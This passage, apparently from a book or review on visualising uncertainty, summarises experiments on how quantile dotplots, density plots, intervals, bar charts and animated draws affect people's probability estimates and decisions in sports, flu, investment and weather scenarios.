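Participants managed a team in a fantasy sports game. Each chart showed two normal distributions on the same horizontal axis, one for the team's score without a new player and one for its score with the player. A vertical line marked 100 points, the score needed to win a $3.17 million award. Without the new player, the forecast always centred on 100, so the team had a 50% chance of winning. Adding the player cost $1 million whether or not the team won.

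If *p* is the chance of winning with the player, paying has an expected value of 3.17*p* − 1, in millions of dollars. Not paying has an expected value of 3.17 × 0.5, or 1.585. The two are equal when *p* = 2.585/3.17, or 81.5%. Someone who wants to maximise expected earnings should pay if *p* is higher than that.

Participants estimated what statisticians call the *probability of superiority*, which here is how many times out of 100 the team would score more points with the player than without. In this game, the chance of winning determines the probability of superiority. When the chance of winning is 81.5%, the new distribution is centred 0.90 standard deviations above the line. The probability of superiority depends on the difference between the two scores, and that difference has a standard deviation √2 times as large as either score's. The same gap is therefore 0.64 standard deviations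 of the difference, which gives a probability of superiority of 74%. Kale, Kay and Hullman used eight probabilities of superiority from 55% to 95%, four on each side of 74%.

Each participant used one format for two blocks of 16 trials. Extra lines marked the means of the two distributions in only one block. Within each block, the standard deviation of the difference between the scores was 5 points in some trials and 15 in others, shown on a fixed axis. The intervals covered 95% of outcomes and the dotplots had 20 dots. The animation showed the same 20 values as the dotplot at 2.5 frames per second and repeated every eight seconds. After each trial, a simulation determined whether the team had won. Participants earned a bonus of 8 cents for every $1 million in their account above a cut-off.

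The analysis includes 622 of the 879 recruits. Most of the others failed at least one of two easy checks, in which the player either made no difference or almost certainly made one. Some were probably careless, but people who couldn't understand their chart would have failed too. All four formats may therefore look better in the results than they would with a general audience.

Kale and colleagues summarised the responses with three measures.

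- The *slope* of the estimates is the change in a person's estimate for each unit of change in the true probability, with both expressed as log odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). A slope of 1 means no bias, and a lower one means that the person underestimates large effects. Someone with a slope of 0.5 who is accurate at 50% will estimate a true 95% as 81%.
- The *point of subjective equality* is the strength of evidence at which a person pays half the time. Ideally, this happens when the chance of winning is 81.5%. People with a lower point pay too readily, and people with a higher one are too reluctant.
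- The *just-noticeable difference* is how much stronger the evidence must become to raise the person's rate of paying from 50% to about 75%. A small value means that the person's decisions respond to small differences between players.

### Different rankings for estimates and decisions

The table shows results for charts without marked means. The errors are in percentage points and average over both spreads.

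| Format | Average error of estimates | Decisions, narrow distributions | Decisions, wide distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile dotplot | 8.6 | Paid too readily | Paid too readily |
| Density plot | 12.4 | Close to ideal | Paid too readily, but among the two least biased |
| Animated draws | 14.0 | Too reluctant | Paid too readily |
| Interval plot | 14.8 | Too reluctant | Paid too readily, but among the two least biased |

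People underestimated the probability of superiority with every format, but least with dotplots. The underestimation with animated draws didn't differ reliably from that with densities or intervals. Someone who answered 75% on every trial without looking at the chart would miss by roughly 12 or 13 points on average, about as much as the users of those three formats. But the size of an error doesn't measure how much a person learned from the chart, because someone who always guesses low may still tell a good player from a poor one.

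Kale and colleagues consider densities without marked means the best format for decisions across narrow and wide distributions. Dotplots with marked means did about as well on narrow distributions. Intervals without marked means did about as well on wide ones, which is better than intervals did in the bus experiment. Dotplot users responded to the smallest differences between players and users of animated draws needed the largest, but the just-noticeable differences for these two formats were only about 1 percentage point apart in the chance of winning.

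Spread had a much larger effect on decisions. Averaged over the four formats without marked means, the chance of winning at which people paid half the time was 0.6 percentage points above the ideal for narrow distributions and 9.5 points below it for wide ones. With wide distributions, they were as likely as not to pay for a player who gave the team a 72% chance of winning, a purchase with an expected loss of $300,000. None of the formats prevented this, so a designer who puts forecasts with very different spreads on one fixed axis can expect this kind of bias with any of the four.

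Marking the means had small effects. Kale and colleagues expected it to draw attention away from the uncertainty, and on narrow distributions it increased the average error of estimates by 0.8 points. On wide distributions it reduced the error by 1.5 points with intervals and 1.0 with densities, and increased it by 0.3 with animated draws. Marking the means made people slightly more reluctant to pay on narrow distributions (by 1.7 points) and slightly more willing to pay on wide ones (by 2.1), so on average it made both biases a little worse. For any single format, few of these effects on decisions were reliable.

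One reason may be that symmetrical densities and dotplots already peak at the mean. Another is that people carried habits from one block to the next. Of 67 people who started with marked means and relied on them, 44 tried to find the means by eye after the marks were removed, so for them the unmarked block did not really test a chart without means. Still, the result agrees with the bus team's pilot tests, where printing the most probable arrival time made little difference.

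### Judging by distance

At the end of each block, participants described how they had used the charts. Kale and colleagues could classify the answers of 442 people. Of these, 275 (62%) said they judged by how far the new distribution lay to the right of the old one and did not mention spread. Only 35 (8%) said they considered that distance relative to the spread.

Two charts show why the distance between the means is a poor guide on its own. The experimenters set this distance by multiplying the standard deviation of the difference by the standardised effect, which is 1.64 for a 95% probability of superiority and 0.58 for 72%.

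| | Narrow chart | Wide chart |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the difference | 5 points | 15 points |
| Gap between the means | 8.2 points | 8.7 points |
| 95% interval without the player | 93.1 to 106.9 | 79.2 to 120.8 |
| 95% interval with the player | 101.3 to 115.2 | 88.0 to 129.5 |
| Probability of superiority | 95% | 72% |
| Chance of winning with the player | 99.0% | 79.5% |
| Expected gain from paying | $0.55 million | −$0.06 million |

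The gap is slightly larger on the wide chart, but only the player on the narrow chart is worth the money. A reader who pays whenever the gap exceeds 6 points will pay for both players. This reader will start paying at a probability of superiority of 88% on the narrow charts, but at 66% on the wide ones.

People's decisions suggest that they relied on distance somewhat less than their descriptions imply. The right policy is to pay when the gap exceeds 3.2 points on a narrow chart and 9.5 on a wide one. The average points of subjective equality, where people were as likely to pay as not, correspond to gaps of about 3.3 and 6.2 points. If everyone had judged by distance alone, these two gaps would have been the same. People required a larger gap on wide charts, but the increase was only about half of what it should have been. Either many of them allowed for spread without mentioning it, or a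 minority with better methods raised the average.

One of those methods, which 160 people (36%) described, was to judge how much of a distribution lay beyond the 100-point line. This is the best approach for the decision because it gives the chance of winning directly. A dotplot user could pay when at least 17 of the new team's 20 dots were past the line. But the method doesn't give the probability of superiority, so someone who correctly read an 81.5% chance of winning and reported that as their estimate would overestimate the true 74%.

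This mistake may have offset some of the underestimation among dotplot users, 42% of whom described the method. It can't explain their whole advantage, since 41% of people who saw animated draws also described the method and their estimates were worse.

A designer who knows which comparison matters can avoid the distance problem by plotting the difference itself. Hullman and colleagues mention this option in the paper that introduced animated draws. For the two charts in the table, the result would be one distribution centred on 8.2 with a standard deviation of 5, and another centred on 8.7 with a standard deviation of 15. The share of each distribution above zero is the probability of superiority. They didn't test such charts because they were comparing general-purpose displays and a chart tailored to the question would have had an unfair advantage, a concern that doesn't apply outside an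 experiment.

### Why good decisions came with poor estimates

Many people in the sports experiment estimated badly but decided well. Kale and colleagues suggest that people may use different mental shortcuts to judge a quantity and to act on it. They connect this with Kahneman and Tversky's distinction between the probability a person perceives and the weight they give it in a decision. They also acknowledge a simpler possibility, that people took less care over the estimates because only the decisions earned money. Either way, they warn designers not to assume that accurate reading leads to good decisions.

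Wu and colleagues re-analysed the data and proposed a different explanation. They put the rational baseline at $1.57 million per trial and the rational benchmark at $1.77 million, so the value of information is $0.20 million. The exact baseline is slightly higher, because never paying earns $1.585 million. Over 32 trials, a participant could expect to earn $1.66 in real money without looking at the charts, and 51 cents more by using them perfectly. This is a stronger incentive than in the bus experiment.

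Decisions scored above the baseline and fairly close to the benchmark with every format. Wu and colleagues then worked out the decision each estimate implied, which was to pay if the estimate was above 74%. These implied decisions scored much worse than the actual decisions. But when they calibrated the estimates, treating each as a signal instead of taking the number literally, the score rose considerably.

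A participant whose estimates have a slope of 0.5 shows how this can happen. This person reports 63% when the true probability is 74%, and doesn't report 74% until the true probability is 89%. Someone who took these estimates literally would turn down many good players. But the estimates rise whenever the true probability does, so an analyst who knows that 63% means 74% can work out the right decision every time.

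Participants' decisions were close to the best possible with the information in their calibrated estimates. Wu and colleagues conclude that participants understood the charts and the decision fairly well but had trouble expressing what they knew as a probability of superiority. That quantity is harder to read from the charts than the chance of winning, and participants didn't need it to decide. Asking how much the player improved the chance of winning would have better tested whether people perceive a probability differently from how they weigh it.

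This explanation fits the results well, but it doesn't rule out that people answered the unpaid question carelessly, and it doesn't remove the bias on wide distributions. The re-analysis combines the two spreads, so if people respond the same way to both charts in the table above, the loss counts as a failure to tell the charts apart (belief loss) rather than as a bad choice. By that measure, dotplots lost the least information and animated draws lost the most.

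Oral and colleagues ran a more direct test in two experiments with 601 people, each of whom made either judgements or the equivalent decisions. The first experiment was inconclusive. In the second, decisions were slightly more accurate than judgements, the opposite of what the team expected. The effects were small, but a mismatch between the two questions may therefore not be the only reason judgements and decisions differ.

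### Animated draws

In earlier experiments by Hullman and colleagues, animated draws led to much smaller errors than static charts. People estimated how often one chemical would have a higher concentration than another in samples of seawater, which is also a probability of superiority. Those who watched the animation were off by 9 to 13 points on average, depending on the pair of distributions, while those who saw error bars or violin plots were off by 35 to 63 points. When people estimated how often a particular one of three chemicals would have the highest concentration, they were off by 14 points with the animation and about 36 with the static charts.

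The formats performed mostly alike on questions about a single quantity. The animation was clearly worse for estimating the mean of a widely spread distribution, with an average error of 9.6 units, compared with 4.2 for violin plots and 2.1 for error bars, which marked the mean.

*Hypothetical Outcome Plots Help Untrained Observers Judge Trends in Ambiguous Data*, by Kale, Nguyen and colleagues, reports the newspaper-editor experiments. Participants saw a year of monthly job figures and judged whether the figures came from a growing or a flat job market. Two reference charts showed how much the figures could vary under each trend. The researchers measured the strength of the evidence by how many times more probable the figures were under one trend than under the other.

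In the first experiment, 50 people used both animated bars and error bars as references. With the animation, they could reach about 75% accuracy on evidence roughly five times weaker than with the error bars (95% interval 1.4 to 15 times). In the second experiment, separate groups used either animated lines or a static chart of many overlaid lines. The animation again allowed people to judge weaker evidence correctly when each frame lasted 400 milliseconds, but at 100 milliseconds the advantage was smaller and unreliable.

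Most people in the second experiment performed similarly whichever chart they used. The difference came largely from a few people who did very badly, most of whom used the static chart. Animation may therefore have prevented some serious failures without helping the typical person much. Participants received a flat $8, so neither experiment shows what people would do with money at stake.

In the sports experiment, animated draws lost their advantage mainly because the static charts did so much better than before. The average error with animation was 14.0 points, not far above the 9 to 13 points for pairs of chemicals. With intervals it was 14.8 points, compared with 38 to 60 for error bars in the seawater experiment. (The measures differ somewhat, since the sports figures come from a curve fitted to the average user, in which individual errors can partly cancel out.)

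Many users of static charts in the seawater experiment gave answers below 50% even though the chemical they were asked about had the higher mean. Hullman and colleagues suspect that these users did not know how to answer. Participants in the sports experiment had 32 trials and a more familiar story. They could also learn that the new player never made the team worse, and knowing this rules out most of the worst answers.

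The advantage of animated draws is that viewers can estimate the probability of superiority by counting how often the new team's score is ahead. This is the best strategy, but only 19 of the 121 people who described their strategy with animated draws used it. More often, people judged the general position of the two distributions or counted how many scores passed the 100-point line. Kale and colleagues suggest that answering two questions on every trial encouraged simpler strategies, and that the line drew attention to the chance of winning.

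The animation also repeated after 20 frames, while the seawater animation had 5,000. Viewers who watched longer could count again but saw no new draws. The dotplots showed the same 20 values for each team all at once, and people estimated more accurately with them.

### When counting dots fails

Counting dots works only when the forecasts differ by enough of them. Fygenson, Bertini and Padilla (2026) tested this in *Croissant Charts* with 808 people, each using one type of chart. Participants saw two normal distributions, one above the other, and said which was more likely to produce a value at or below a threshold, or that both were equally likely. The narrower distribution was always the right answer.

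Among people who saw 20-dot plots, 68% described counting. This group did better than the other groups when the two standard deviations were 2 and 5, 3 and 5, or 4 and 5, but did worst when they were 4.5 and 5. In that last pair, the dots were in nearly the same positions, so the two plots looked almost the same. The odds of a correct answer for this pair were about seven times higher with ordinary density plots than with dotplots.

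People using density plots most often compared the heights of the curves. This works when the two curves enclose the same area, because the narrower one is then taller. But designers sometimes stretch the curves to the same height to save space. Keeping the areas equal made the odds of a correct answer about 3.5 times higher (95% interval 2.2 to 5.8), while the equivalent change made little difference for people using dotplots.

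Fygenson and colleagues also tested a hybrid called the croissant chart, which divides a density into vertical slices of equal probability and puts a dot in each. When all charts had equal heights, the version with 20 slices led to more correct answers than a plain density for every pair, and it did not fail on the closest pair as the dotplot did. But only 33% of its users described counting, and its users did worse than people with dotplots on the three easier pairs. Participants did not have to act on their comparisons, so the chart's effect on decisions is unknown.

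## Bar charts against densities and intervals in health, aid and investment decisions

In the fantasy-sports experiment, people made their best estimates and their best decisions with different formats, possibly because a chart helps when its form suits the question the reader has to answer. The idea goes back at least to *Graphical communication of uncertain quantities to non-technical people* (Ibrekk and Morgan, 1987), which tested nine displays on well-educated people with little technical training and found that different displays worked best for different questions.

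*Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, written for the European Food Safety Authority, reports that error bars and box plots worked well when people needed the mean, and cumulative plots worked better when they needed a probability. A later experiment described in the guidance had the same result, although its participants thought error bars and box plots were more useful for making decisions than cumulative plots. In *Graphical uncertainty representations for ensemble predictions*, people's readings depended on the display, the type of estimate they had to make and their numeracy.

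These results are not very surprising, because in each case people could read the answer off the best chart. It is less clear that matching a chart to a question also improves decisions, which usually require more than one number.

### Advice about influenza

Since 2013, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has run a weekly challenge in which teams give probabilities for the week the flu season will start, the week it will peak, how bad the peak will be and how much flu there will be next week. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used these forecasts to test the psychologist Barbara Tversky's theory that bars suit separate categories because each bar encloses something, while lines suit continuous quantities because they connect things. In earlier experiments, viewers described bar graphs as comparisons between separate items and line graphs as trends, even when a graph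 had only two data points.

The researchers randomly assigned 301 people from Mechanical Turk to a bar chart, a tree map (a rectangle divided into blocks whose areas represent probabilities), a density plot or a 90% interval. Participants then advised hypothetical friends on four decisions. Two decisions, when to send vaccination reminders and when to stop taking a vulnerable child to daycare, required choosing a week, which the researchers treated as a category. The other two, how many hospital patients to transfer before the peak and whether to travel, depended on the amount of flu, a continuous quantity. The theory predicted that bar charts and tree maps would work better for choosing a week, and densities and intervals for the other two decisions.

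For each decision, participants earned one point for reading the relevant value from the chart and another for identifying the range it should fall in. The table shows average scores out of 2.

| Decision | Type | Bar chart (70 people) | Tree map (70) | Density plot (77) | 90% interval (84) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When to send reminders | Category | 1.43 | 1.33 | 1.34 | 1.20 |
| When to stop daycare | Category | 1.70 | 1.41 | 1.36 | 1.24 |
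| How many patients to transfer | Quantity | 1.47 | 1.34 | 1.39 | 0.82 |
| Whether to travel | Quantity | 1.43 | 1.37 | 1.18 | 1.31 |

The prediction failed. The bar chart had the highest score for every decision. The bar chart and tree map together averaged about 0.4 points out of 4 higher than the other two displays on the category decisions, and slightly more than that on the quantity decisions, where they were predicted to score lower. The differences between displays varied between decisions by more than chance would explain, but not in the predicted pattern.

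The researchers suggest that people did well with bar charts because that format was the most familiar to them. Another possible reason is that the forecasting teams submit probabilities for separate bins, which a bar chart shows directly. The tallest bar marks the most likely bin, while someone who sees only an interval has to guess where in the range the most likely value lies.

Familiarity does not fit well as an explanation because people who said they already knew their assigned display scored lower on average, though they were more confident. People who reported a medical background, a third of the sample, scored about 1.7 points lower out of 8 after adjustment for other characteristics. The researchers suspect that both groups were overconfident and took less care. Some participants may also have rushed through the survey and agreed with whatever it asked, which would produce the same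 pattern. The results were similar without the 20 people who failed all four attention checks, but excluding them would remove only the most careless participants.

Participants gave similar advice whichever chart they saw. Between 30% and 36% recommended the trip, and the average number of patients they recommended transferring ranged from 29 to 42, with no significant difference. The experiment also couldn't show which advice was better, because the researchers didn't specify how bad a cancelled trip or an infection would be. They paid participants $5 whatever they answered. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) describes a task without this problem, in which participants had clear incentives and an explicit threshold for acting, and had to pass comprehension checks first.

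### Choosing for orphans and for a sports team

The flu researchers varied what the decision was about. Oral and colleagues kept the problem the same but asked one group to judge ("What is the best option?") and another to decide ("What do you choose?").

In the humanitarian scenario, the imaginary country of Syldavia was at war and its orphans needed supplies. Participants could pay one of four organisations to deliver them before the borders closed, or wait for free aid from neighbouring countries. In the sports scenario, they could buy one of four players or none. Each option had a chance of success *p*, a gain if it succeeded and a cost if it failed, so its expected value was *p* × gain − (1 − *p*) × cost. If an organisation has an 80% chance of delivering goods worth 50 and costs 20 if it fails, its expected value is 36. If another has a 90% chance of delivering goods worth 30 and costs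 10 if it fails, its expected value is 26. A participant who always picks the option most likely to succeed will sometimes miss the one with the highest expected value.

Every participant used a quantile dotplot, a density plot and a "probability bar" (a horizontal bar showing the exact chance of success). They used each display in both scenarios at three levels of difficulty, for 18 trials in all. Oral and colleagues scored each answer from 0 (the option with the lowest expected value) to 1 (the option with the highest).

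The first of the team's two experiments may have been inconclusive because it was too easy, since many people had perfect scores. The second had harder options and more emphatic wording ("Consider that this is your decision"). In that experiment, the people who decided did slightly better than those who judged, with all three displays in the humanitarian scenario but only with the probability bar in the sports scenario. The people who judged were also more likely to choose to do nothing, which was always the worst or second-worst option. Oral and colleagues suggest that feeling responsible for the orphans may have made the people who decided concentrate harder and prefer to act.

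Unlike the fantasy-sports experiment, which compared an estimate with a choice, this one compared two ways of asking for a choice. Its participants never estimated a probability. Neither group had money at stake, and the tasks differed only in wording. The team also tested many combinations of scenario and display without correcting for the number of tests.

The results give little reason to use one format for judgements and another for decisions. Finding a clear difference with one display and an unclear one with another doesn't show that the displays differ, as the team recognises when comparing the scenarios. They consider the probability-bar result consistent with the good decisions people made with intervals in the fantasy-sports experiment. But a probability bar, unlike a 95% interval, shows the exact chance of success.

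Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. In an earlier experiment that the team cites, participants picked one of 20 houses by price and size, either for themselves or as an estate agent for a client. Those choosing for themselves were less accurate.

### How much to put into stocks

The economist Paul Samuelson once offered colleagues a bet on a coin toss, in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One colleague refused a single bet but said he would accept a hundred of them. *Loss aversion*, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, can explain this. Suppose a loss feels 2.5 times as bad as its dollar amount. A single bet then has an average value of 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 250, or −25, so it is unattractive. Someone who looks only at the total of two bets faces a 25% chance of winning $400, a 50% chance of winning $100 and a 25% chance of losing $200. The average value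 is now +25, so they accept. After a hundred bets, the chance of an overall loss is less than 1 in 2,000.

In *Myopic Loss Aversion and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, Benartzi and Thaler (1993) applied this reasoning to investment. They called the combination of loss aversion and frequent evaluation *myopic loss aversion*. Stocks lose money in many single years but seldom over 30 years, so people who check their returns every year may avoid stocks even when saving for a distant retirement. This could help explain why stocks have historically earned so much more than government bonds, a gap too large for ordinary caution about risk to account for. In their simulations, the size of the gap was consistent with investors who evaluate their portfolios about once a year.

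The designer of a chart has to choose whether to show one-year or long-term returns, and that choice can affect the period over which investors judge a fund. In *Risk Aversion or Myopia?* (1999), Benartzi and Thaler showed university staff bar charts of the returns on a stock fund and a bond fund. Everyone was supposed to be investing for 30 years. Those who saw one-year returns put an average of 42% into stocks, while those who saw annualised 30-year returns put in 82%.

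Wesslen, Karduni and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of uncertainty visualizations on myopic loss aversion and equity premium puzzle*, repeated the experiment and added other formats. They analysed decisions by 198 people from Mechanical Turk who owned stocks, bonds or similar investments. Participants divided their money between two unnamed funds, one based on the S&P 500 stock index and the other on US Treasury bonds. They made this decision seven times, each time with charts of returns over a different period (1, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 years), but the investment always lasted 30 years. Each decision earned a bonus of 5 to 25 cents that depended on a simulated return.

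In the first round, everyone used bar charts. The average allocation to stocks was much lower with one-year returns than with 30-year returns, and it stopped rising at about 15 years. These levels were close to those in the original experiment. In the second round, each person used one of eight formats, with about 25 people per format. The formats were a table, the same bar chart, an interval plot with or without the mean, a dot plot, a density plot, and animated draws with or without the full set of returns in the background.

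Participants who saw bar charts or either kind of interval plot put the most into stocks, about 60% to 65% when shown one-year returns and more than 80% when shown long-term returns. Animated draws and dot plots led to lower allocations. Participants' comments may explain the difference. Some who saw animated draws said they put more money into whichever fund moved around less, while some who saw intervals said they compared the dark bands that held the middle 66% of returns and paid less attention to the extremes.

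People shown density plots put about 60% into stocks, whatever the evaluation period. Wesslen and colleagues estimate that a 37-year-old who invested $50,000 this way would have about $450,000 at retirement, compared with the $600,000 or more expected from the allocations people made with bar charts and intervals.

These results depend on the team's choice to score each allocation by its expected return, which meant that putting everything into stocks was always best. Participants only had to work out which fund had the higher average, and an interval plot with the mean marked shows this directly. The good results for intervals therefore agree with the older experiments, in which error bars worked well for estimating means. They also fit the poor results for intervals in the bus experiment, where riders needed to judge the early tail of the distribution.

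Scoring by expected return also favours any chart that makes risk less noticeable. Someone who needs a minimum amount at retirement might reasonably hold some bonds, and the team says other formats could work better for that goal. The dollar estimates leave out taxes and inflation.

The allocations can also be judged by their consistency. The investment was the same on every trial, so a person with stable preferences should have chosen the same split each time. Allocations were most consistent with density plots. Wesslen and colleagues suspect, probably rightly, that this was because people couldn't easily find the averages on the smooth curves. They probably hadn't overcome their loss aversion, because they had responded to the evaluation period in the usual way with bar charts in the first round. The comparison between formats is also weaker because people who kept the bar chart for the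 second round had already practised with it, while everyone else had to learn a new display.

### Doubts about the effect of long-term returns

Loss aversion may not explain all of the effect of evaluation period, because most people also find it hard to work out how yearly returns compound over decades. One euro grows to about €4 in 30 years at 5% a year but to about €17 at 10%, and a chart of one-year returns doesn't make this obvious. *Myopic loss aversion* (Klos, 2013) showed students the charts from the 1999 experiment and found a much smaller effect. Students allocated 57.7% to stocks when shown one-year returns and 64.8% when shown 30-year returns.

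Klos also asked some of the students what one euro in each fund would be worth after 30 years. Only 49% gave reasonable answers after seeing one-year returns, compared with 70% after seeing 30-year returns. Students with reasonable answers put about 75% into stocks, and the rest put in less than 55%. Stock allocations in this subsample differed by about 6 percentage points between the two charts, which was not statistically significant. Klos's analysis links about 5 of those points to the difference in estimates. But students who understood investment better may have both estimated well and accepted more risk, so the estimates themselves might not have changed anyone's allocation.

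In *Does Aggregated Returns Disclosure Increase Portfolio Risk Taking?* (2017), Beshears, Choi and colleagues used a more realistic task. People divided $325 among real funds and received the value of their portfolio a year later. Showing them long-term returns did not change how much they put into stocks. A 2011 version of the paper reports follow-up tests in which similar effects disappeared when the researchers changed the distribution of returns or made people wait several days to see the result.

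By contrast, *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking* (Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger, 2024) reports myopic loss aversion in all six versions of an experiment with 2,245 students. Participants invested more in a risky asset when they made decisions and received results for three periods at a time instead of one. The differences ranged from 0.27 to 0.45 standard deviations and persisted with more realistic returns. The experiment varied how often people made decisions and saw results, not the returns shown on a chart. Myopic loss aversion seems real, but there is much weaker evidence that a chart of long-term returns changes what people do with their savings.

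### Trends and comparisons in official statistics

A statistical agency doesn't always know what decision its readers have to make, but it may know whether they want to see a trend or compare two figures. Van der Laan, de Jonge and Solcer (2015), in *Effect of Displaying Uncertainty in Line and Bar Charts*, tested both tasks at Statistics Netherlands. The survey was meant for analysts, policy makers and journalists, but 78 of the 108 people who completed it worked at the agency and only 7 were policy makers. Another 98 people started but did not finish, probably because the survey was harder than expected, so the results mostly describe people who work with data and were persistent enough to finish. The charts also showed estimates of past values, not forecasts.

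Each person saw five kinds of line chart, each with different data. They judged whether there was an upward trend and whether the value had probably risen from one year to the next. A trend counted as real if it was statistically significant.

| Chart | Trend correct | Yearly change correct |
|---|---|---|
| Line alone | 74.7% | 67.6% |
| Line with shaded band | 88.9% | 67.6% |
| Line with error bars | 81.7% | 66.7% |
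| Shaded band alone | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Error bars alone | 85.5% | 82.4% |

People judged trends least accurately when they saw only the line, and they were too ready to see an increase. The percentages have standard errors of 3 to 5 points, so the order of the other four charts is uncertain. People judged yearly changes better without the line, apparently because its slope made small changes look real.

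The scoring may have contributed to that result. For a yearly change, the correct answer was "no" whenever the two intervals overlapped by more than half, so people shown only the intervals could see what determined the answer. Van der Laan and colleagues acknowledge that this could unfairly disadvantage the plain line.

For bar charts, respondents had to say which of two values was larger, and their answers were scored by a different rule. Choosing the value with the lower point estimate was always wrong, and calling the two equal was wrong if their intervals didn't overlap. This time people made more mistakes when the chart left out the point estimates. Each scoring rule favoured charts that displayed the quantity it used, which is why the two results seem to conflict on whether to show a point estimate. They are better evidence for showing readers the quantity they need than for any particular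 chart. Even without a marked point estimate, more than half of the respondents gave a single number when asked to read a value, usually the middle of the interval.

### The best format for each question

The evidence supports matching a chart to the information a reader needs, but not the broader theory that bars suit categories and curves suit quantities. In the table, a dagger marks results that rest on one study. Each result applies only to the formats compared.

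| Question | Format that did best | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What is the average outcome? | Error bar or box plot, especially with the mean marked | Ibrekk and Morgan; later experiment in *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* |
| How likely is an outcome above a threshold or within a range? | Cumulative plot | The same two experiments |
| Which week or level is most likely? | Bar chart† | Influenza experiment |
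| How often will one quantity exceed another? | Quantile dotplot†; animated draws in a comparison without dotplots† | Fantasy-sports experiment; seawater experiment |
| Is a better chance of a prize worth the price? | Density plot without marked means† | Fantasy-sports experiment |
| When should a rider leave for the bus? | Disputed: 50-dot plot or a well-chosen sentence† | Two analyses of the bus experiment |
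| Which of five risky options is best? | No clear winner† | Oral and colleagues |
| Which split of savings has the highest expected return? | Interval plot or bar chart† | Wesslen and colleagues |
| Is there an upward trend? | Line with a shaded band, by a small margin† | Van der Laan and colleagues |
| Did the value rise from one year to the next? | Error bars or a shaded band, without a line† | Van der Laan and colleagues |

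## How readers misread intervals and bars

A chart that suits the question can still mislead someone who doesn't know what its marks stand for. Many experiments can't detect this because the researchers tell participants that a chart shows uncertainty before asking about it. Joslyn and Savelli (2021), in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, point out that people who come across a forecast on a website aren't told this. They recommend that researchers first ask people what they think the chart means.

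### Reading the ends of an interval as a high and a low

Suppose a weather site forecasts a daytime high of 41°F and draws a bracket around it from 38°F to 44°F. The bracket is an 80% prediction interval for the high alone, but many people would read 44°F as the day's high and 38°F as the night's low. Joslyn and Savelli call this a *deterministic construal error*: the reader mistakes a display of uncertainty for a forecast of definite values.

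In the experiments behind Savelli and Joslyn (2013), *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non‐Expert Users*, researchers discovered by accident that some people mistake the end of an interval for the most likely value. Participants saw brackets for the daytime high and the night-time low, with a prominent key that defined each number. When asked for the most likely high, some gave the top of the bracket instead of the middle, and when asked for the most likely low, some gave the bottom. In all, 36% made the mistake, and the researchers tried several ways to prevent it.

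| Version of the forecast | Readers who made the error |
|---|---|
| Solid bracket with a key | 36% |
| Bracket with broken lines | About the same |
| Bar with blurred, transparent ends | About the same |
| Bracket turned round so that people read the best forecast first | About the same |
| Key placed inside the forecast | About the same |
| Added line joining the day's high to the night's low | Error persisted |
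| Best forecast with a plus-or-minus number | Error persisted |
| Text alone | At most 6% |

In *A corrigendum on Visualizing uncertainty for non-expert end users*, Joslyn and Savelli give the text version as "80% chance that the daytime high will be between 38F and 44F." They suspect that a picture makes a forecast seem more concrete and therefore more certain. But the plus-or-minus version was barely a picture, and people who misread it had to add or subtract to reach the wrong answer. The text version may have worked partly because it put the range and its meaning in one sentence, so people couldn't read one without the other.

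Familiarity probably contributes too. Weather sites often show a high and a low, and *Decision making with visualizations* suggests that people may have read the bracket that way instead of learning its meaning from the key. In a later experiment, fewer people made the error after the first trial, but having the experimenter read the key aloud didn't help, so people may need to use the forecast before they understand it.

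Readers who made this error expected hotter days and colder nights than the best forecasts, which affected their decisions about issuing heat and freeze warnings. But decisions with the bracket were about as good overall as decisions with the text, possibly because the misreading is harmless for some decisions. The low has a 10% chance of falling below the bottom of an 80% interval, so a reader who mistakes the bottom for the night's low will salt whenever the risk of freezing is at least 10%. In the car park example, where salting is worthwhile above a 9.1% risk, this reader makes the right choice on all four kinds of night. If salting were worthwhile only above 50%, the same reader would waste a lot of salt.

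People make similar mistakes with other displays. Hurricane maps often show a cone that widens as the storm's future path becomes less certain, and many viewers think the storm is growing. Telling people that the cone's width is unrelated to the storm's size or intensity weakened this impression. A third of the professional weather forecasters in one study read darker colours on a map as more rain, when the colours showed a higher chance of rain. Some people misread even a plain "30% chance of rain", expecting rain in 30% of the area or for 30% of the time. Fewer people made that mistake when the forecast also gave the chance of no rain.

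Explanations can therefore help if they rule out the specific misreading, although the line joining the high and low was meant to do this and failed. For a single interval, text is the better-tested choice. Savelli and Joslyn found that it did as well as the pictures on understanding, trust and decisions. However, text can't replace a map or show the shape of a distribution.

### Taking a precise average for a predictable outcome

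A confidence interval for an average can be much narrower than a prediction interval for one outcome. Suppose the lows on 100 similar nights have a mean of 5°C and a standard deviation of 4°C. The standard error of the mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size, here 4/√100, or 0.4°C. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 4.2°C to 5.8°C. The 95% prediction interval for the next night uses the standard deviation instead of the standard error, so it is ten times as wide, running from about −2.8°C to 12.8°C.

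A person who mistakes the confidence interval for the range of likely temperatures on the next night will rule out frost and leave the car park unsalted, even though the chance of freezing is 10.6%. More data makes the mistake worse. With 10,000 nights, the confidence interval shrinks to about 4.9°C to 5.1°C, but the next night is no more predictable than before.

Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020), in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, tested how much people would pay when shown each kind of interval. Participants imagined competing to slide a boulder further than an equally skilled opponent, for a prize of 250 "Ice Dollars". They could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average instead of 100. Individual slides had a standard deviation of 15.3 metres, so renting the special boulder raised the chance of winning only from 50%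 to 57%. The rental was therefore worth 17.5 Ice Dollars to someone maximising expected winnings.

The researchers calculated the intervals from 1,000 slides of each boulder. The two confidence intervals were far apart and each about 2 metres wide. The prediction intervals were each about 60 metres wide and mostly overlapped. The table shows average answers for the special boulder.

| | Correct answer | Confidence interval | Confidence interval on a wider axis | Prediction interval | Animated draws |
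|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment, first experiment | 17.5 | 80 | – | 50 | – |
| Payment, first experiment, caption describing both intervals | 17.5 | 72 | – | 54 | – |
| Chance of winning, first experiment | 57% | 86% | – | 67% | – |
| Payment, second experiment | 17.5 | 88 | 70 | 52 | 49 |

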